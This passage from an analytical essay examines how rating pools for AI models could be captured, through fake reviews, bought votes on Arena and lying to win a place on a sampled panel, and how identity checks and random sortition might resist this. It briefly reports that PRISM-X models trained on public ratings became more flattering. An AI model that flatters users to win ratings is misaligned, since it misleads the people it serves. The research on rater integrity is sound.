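Two larger cases followed in the spring of 2026. In April the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews by its own employees. TruHeight had also rewarded real customers for five-star reviews, some of them on Amazon. The rewards were a refund or 10% off the next order, according to *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026). The company accepted a $4 million judgment but will pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, it cannot afford the rest.

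In May the government sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago company that allegedly created thousands of listings for repair firms that did not exist. The FTC says the company posted fake five-star reviews to dilute the one-star reviews from real customers.

In November, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to a much larger settlement of $100 million. The FTC had accused it of misleading shoppers about reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews. The company did not admit liability, and it is unclear how much of the payment relates to reviews.

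Whether such penalties deter sellers depends on the chance of being caught. If TruHeight had 3,000 fake reviews, its $750,000 payment came to less than $250 for each, since it also covered false health claims. Even at $250, a seller who makes $20 from each fake review would profit on average unless the chance of paying the penalty was above 8%. With so few cases in two years, most sellers probably think the chance is far lower. *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project (Osborne, 2026), found that sellers were still openly recruiting reviewers through Facebook with free products or commissions.

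The FTC has also become more lenient towards the makers of AI writing tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generates reviews. It later reversed the order after concluding that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation, according to LexBlog. Businesses that post fake reviews still break the rule, but the companies whose tools make those reviews easy to write are less likely to face FTC action.

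None of these cases involved votes on AI models. A star rating with no text counts as a review under the rule, but a vote for one anonymous answer over another may not.

### What carries over to AI feedback

Several of these lessons should hold for AI feedback. Anyone who wants to influence a pool of paid raters could hire raters with long histories, just as an Amazon seller hires established reviewers. Checking raters' past work would make this more expensive but wouldn't stop it. Slow removal would be an even bigger problem for AI feedback. Amazon can delete a review after 100 days and correct the average, but a developer that has trained a model on bought ratings would have to train it again.

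The methods economists used to measure fake hotel reviews are harder to apply to AI rankings. Economists could compare many hotels whose owners and neighbours were public knowledge, including chain hotels that had little reason to cheat. Only a few developers compete for the top of an AI ranking, and all of them have a great deal to gain, so none can serve as a similar baseline. A researcher could compare each model's score on an open site with its score from a hired panel, and check whether the gap was widest for the developers with the most at stake. But with only a dozen developers, one company's real popularity among enthusiasts could produce the same result as fraud.

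The rewards differ too. A seller of $25 gadgets sees within weeks whether bought reviews have paid for themselves, but an AI developer would struggle to tell how much revenue a higher rank had brought in. A large developer, like a hotel chain, would also suffer badly if it were caught. Start-ups and people who bet on the rankings have less reputation to lose, and the bettors can calculate their profit in advance.

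## Choosing the raters: identity checks and random sampling

Fake votes, bought reviews and hidden payments all start with people who decide to join a pool. An operator can instead choose the raters, much as a court chooses a jury. Someone who has bet on an AI ranking can then join only if the operator happens to pick them.

AI developers and researchers have tried this with paid samples of the public. Nobody has much reason to capture a panel that changes nothing, so it matters how much each panel influenced a model.

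### Panels that judged AI models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, or list of principles, for a chatbot. During training, an AI judge decides which of two answers fits a principle better, and its choices replace some of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make. A survey company recruited the participants to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own after 30 votes.

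The organisers used a form of bridging to choose among the proposals. Software split the voters into two groups by opinion, and each proposal's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A proposal needed about 0.72 to pass. One with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74. One with 98% support in the larger group and 65% in the smaller would have the same overall support but score only 0.64. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, but it only protects minorities that the software identifies as a group.

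Huang and colleagues then trained two small models with different constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. However, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that both models' answers were closer to liberals' opinions than to conservatives'. The panel controlled only one part of the training, and the rest was the same for both models.

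Neither was a commercial product. The process added only one principle to a released model, Claude 3, which was that it should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities (Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone rules with a constitution that explains the reasoning behind its principles, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026).

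*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger panel, in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated their replies directly. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, including 300 people each from the United States and Britain, matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. GPT models ranked significantly lower than on Arena, and some small open models ranked higher. But the PRISM researchers steered people towards values and controversies, while Arena's visitors brought more coding and other practical tasks, so the different rankings aren't evidence that anyone had captured Arena.

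The researchers also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how much everyone else liked that model. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white people chose well for the sample as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. An average can therefore hide a loss to a minority even when nobody tries to rig the result.

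Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the ratings to train versions of a small Llama model and brought back 530 of the participants to judge them. People preferred the new models to the original, but these models were also more flattering, wordier and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user. Careful recruitment did not prevent the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, because a broad sample of the public also likes flattery.

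OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Participants agreed about 80% of the time with an AI model that ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. This figure may overstate their agreement with the Spec itself, because the model's earlier training included data on human preferences.

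The disagreements led to proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers such as mass manipulation, which a person judging one prompt at a time had little reason to think about. That is a sensible reason to reject a proposal, but it also means that the panel's role was only advisory. The account was published before the changes took effect, so it reports no resulting change in a model.

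These projects show that organisations can recruit a broad panel and train a model on its views. They are a poor test of whether such a panel would resist capture, because the panels had so little power over commercial models that few people would have tried to capture them.

### Who accepts the invitation

The organisers of these panels picked balanced groups from people who had signed up to do paid online studies, so none of the panels was a random sample of the public. Anthropic's panel also included only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In the pilot, which did not have this screening, many people had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But discussing a subject takes more interest than hearing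 of it, so the screening probably favoured enthusiasts and worried people.

Citizens' assemblies come closer to random selection. These are panels of ordinary people who meet to discuss a public question, and organisers recruit them by inviting thousands of people at random. But Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, point out that only a fraction of those invited are willing to take part, and that some groups accept more often than others. (Sortition means choosing representatives by lot.)

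Low acceptance can undo much of the benefit of random invitations. In the earlier example of 10,000 potential voters, all 200 interested people took part in an open vote but only a tenth of the others did, so 17% of the voters were interested. If the operator instead invites 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, about 20 of those invited will be interested.

| Share of disinterested people who accept | Panel size | Interested share, if all 20 accept |
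|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 50% | 510 | 4% |
| 10% | 118 | 17% |

At 10% acceptance, the interested share is the same as in the open vote. Random invitations still prevent people from bringing in friends or voting under several names. But an operator who wants a disinterested panel should spend money on persuading indifferent people to accept, for example through higher pay or shorter sessions.

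Some groups accept invitations more often than others, and assembly organisers usually correct for this with quotas. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women. The software that many organisers once used met the quotas but gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance of any volunteer being selected as high as the quotas allow. The largest pool among the ten assemblies studied had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places. The older method gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03%, while Leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%.

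Quotas correct only for traits that the organisers measure. A panel can have the right number of graduates and pensioners even if every member accepted the invitation because they felt strongly about the subject. According to DemocracySpot's *New publication*, some critics of assemblies consider true representativeness unattainable and would rather focus on preventing organised minorities from dominating.

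### Lying to get selected

Organisers could set quotas for opinions as well, but volunteers report their own traits and may lie. Suppose organisers want a ten-person panel on climate policy, with five people who worry about climate change and five who don't. If 95 of 100 volunteers are worried, each of them has a 5 in 95 chance of selection. If one of them claims to be unworried, that person's chance rises to 5 in 6, because only six people are then competing for the other five places.

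| Volunteers | Worried person's chance if honest | Chance after lying |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 83% |
| 1,000, in the same proportions | 0.5% | 10% |

If the liar is selected, the panel has six worried members while its organisers believe it is evenly balanced. Recruiting more volunteers makes the liar much less likely to be selected, although lying still raises their chance nearly twentyfold.

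Leximin can make this worse when there are several quotas, because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest ones. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* that volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a place by guessing which rare combination of traits the panel needs and claiming to have it.

The obvious alternative is to make the highest chance as low as possible, but this often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its main version minimises

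highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance.

The first part grows when someone is almost certain to be chosen, and the second when someone has almost no chance. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks was nearly as fair as Leximin and nearly as hard to manipulate as the method designed only to prevent manipulation. Goldilocks can't help in the climate example, where a single quota fixes everyone's chances.

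This research assumes that liars know how the selection works and who else has volunteered, and that lying has no downside for them. It is evidence that dishonest volunteers could get onto a panel, but not that any have. Organisers can check volunteers' ages and addresses against documents, but not their opinions.

### Drop-out, lobbying and the choice of questions

People also leave panels, and those who care least about the subject may leave first. If a panel of 100 includes 10 interested people and 30 of the others leave, the interested share rises from 10% to 14%. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) use past records to estimate who is likely to drop out and choose reserves accordingly. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) try to choose a panel that will still be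 balanced after people leave. Both methods depend on measured traits, so neither would detect that the remaining members cared more about the result.

A long-running panel also gives lobbyists time to influence its members. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes assemblies of around 100 people that meet for 5 to 30 days over many weeks or months. A company that learned the members' names could try to win over a few of them, which would be much easier than swaying millions of Arena visitors. A rater who does one anonymous session lasting about an hour, as in PRISM, is much harder to reach in time.

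Keeping the names secret protects the members but could make people suspect that the organisers picked their friends. Baharav and Flanigan describe a way to address this suspicion, in which the organisers publish an anonymised list of possible panels, typically 1,000, and then draw one in public. Any volunteer can work out their own chance of selection by counting how many of the panels include them.

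Whoever writes the questions can still influence the results, even with secrecy and a fair lottery. PRISM offers good evidence of this, because the same people ranked models differently depending on the subject. Zephyr-7B, a small model, did well in conversations about controversial issues but not in those where people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. An organiser who wanted Claude 2 to win could have improved its chances by leaving out controversial issues, without excluding any raters.

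Organisers made many such choices in the AI panels. OpenAI selected the prompts and generated the answers for people to rank. Anthropic's participants could write their own principles, but moderation and the removal of invalid entries left only 275 of their 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project, which moderated them, rejected some as hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible. The organisers set the cut-off score so that the public's constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own. They disclosed all this, so outsiders can at least disagree with particular decisions.

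### Proving that a voter is one person

An operator who wants to keep a pool open can still limit each person to one account. Asking for a passport would achieve this, but it would also create a record of who said what. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, August 2024) proposes a more private method. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential, which they keep on their phone. When they join a website, the phone proves that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym for that person, which stays the same on every visit.

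If someone tried to open a second account with the same credential, it would produce the same pseudonym, and the site could refuse the account. This gives the site much of the protection that theorists seek by making false names harder to create. But if the site accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may still be able to open three accounts.

The main objection is that people may fear a credential will link their opinions to their legal identity, and so withhold their views or decline to take part. Adler and colleagues reply that the cryptography prevents tracing even if the issuer and the website work together. This is a strong technical answer, but most users can't check it themselves, and websites can still identify people in other ways, such as by tracking their browsing. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues suggest audits and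 a choice of issuers to limit this kind of power.

Credentials could also change who takes part. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and others would find the process too much trouble. The paper reports that Worldcoin, the largest related system, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, fewer than the number of people who now visit Arena each month. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded Worldcoin's developer, and two of the paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI, although the paper endorses no particular system. A later study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), recommends ways to balance security, usability and trust, and describes systems that identify people by their irises.

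Even a perfect credential shows only that a person opened the account. It doesn't show whether a chatbot made the judgment or whether someone paid for it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people could buy or steal credentials, but credentials would still make an attack more expensive. In the earlier Arena example, 900 accounts cost an attacker $450. If borrowing a real person's credential cost $20, the same number would cost $18,000, more than the $15,000 the attacker hoped to win. That would still be a trivial sum for a large company, and a fan club of 900 sincere people would vote without being paid.

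### What each kind of pool costs

| | Open pool | Vetted pool | Sampled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No pay for raters | A median advertised rate of $50 an hour, and up to $400 for specialists | £9 an hour in PRISM |
| Speed | Continuous | Quick once the operator has screened people | A month for PRISM; weeks or months for an assembly |
| Expertise | Whatever visitors happen to have | High, if the checks work | Mostly that of ordinary users |
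| Breadth | Many people, but only those who choose to come | Narrow | Wide, for the traits that the organisers measure |
| Easiest route for an interested person | Turn up, perhaps with several accounts | Get hired, or take outside money once inside | Accept when others decline, or misstate a trait |

Sampling costs far less than deliberation. PRISM's participants spent an average of 70 minutes each, so their pay came to about £15,750, or 23p for each of the 68,371 ratings. At the same hourly rate, an assembly of 100 people meeting for between 5 and 30 eight-hour days would cost from £36,000 to £216,000 in pay alone. A developer could afford either, but an assembly would be too slow to judge every new version of a model.

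Sample size also matters. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from groups of 100 PRISM participants were noisy and barely separated the ten best models. Identifying the best of several close models would therefore require a much larger panel, whereas Arena gets large numbers of votes for free.

Experts are harder to recruit by random sampling. A thousand randomly chosen adults would include only a handful of doctors, too few to judge medical answers. An operator could instead vet a large group of doctors and then choose at random which of them judge each answer. If 1% of the group secretly take money from a drug company and three doctors judge each answer, the chance that at least two of the three are paid by the company is about 0.03%. If doctors could choose which answers to judge, two paid ones could pick the same answer. Random assignment would not help with an interest that nearly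 all doctors share.
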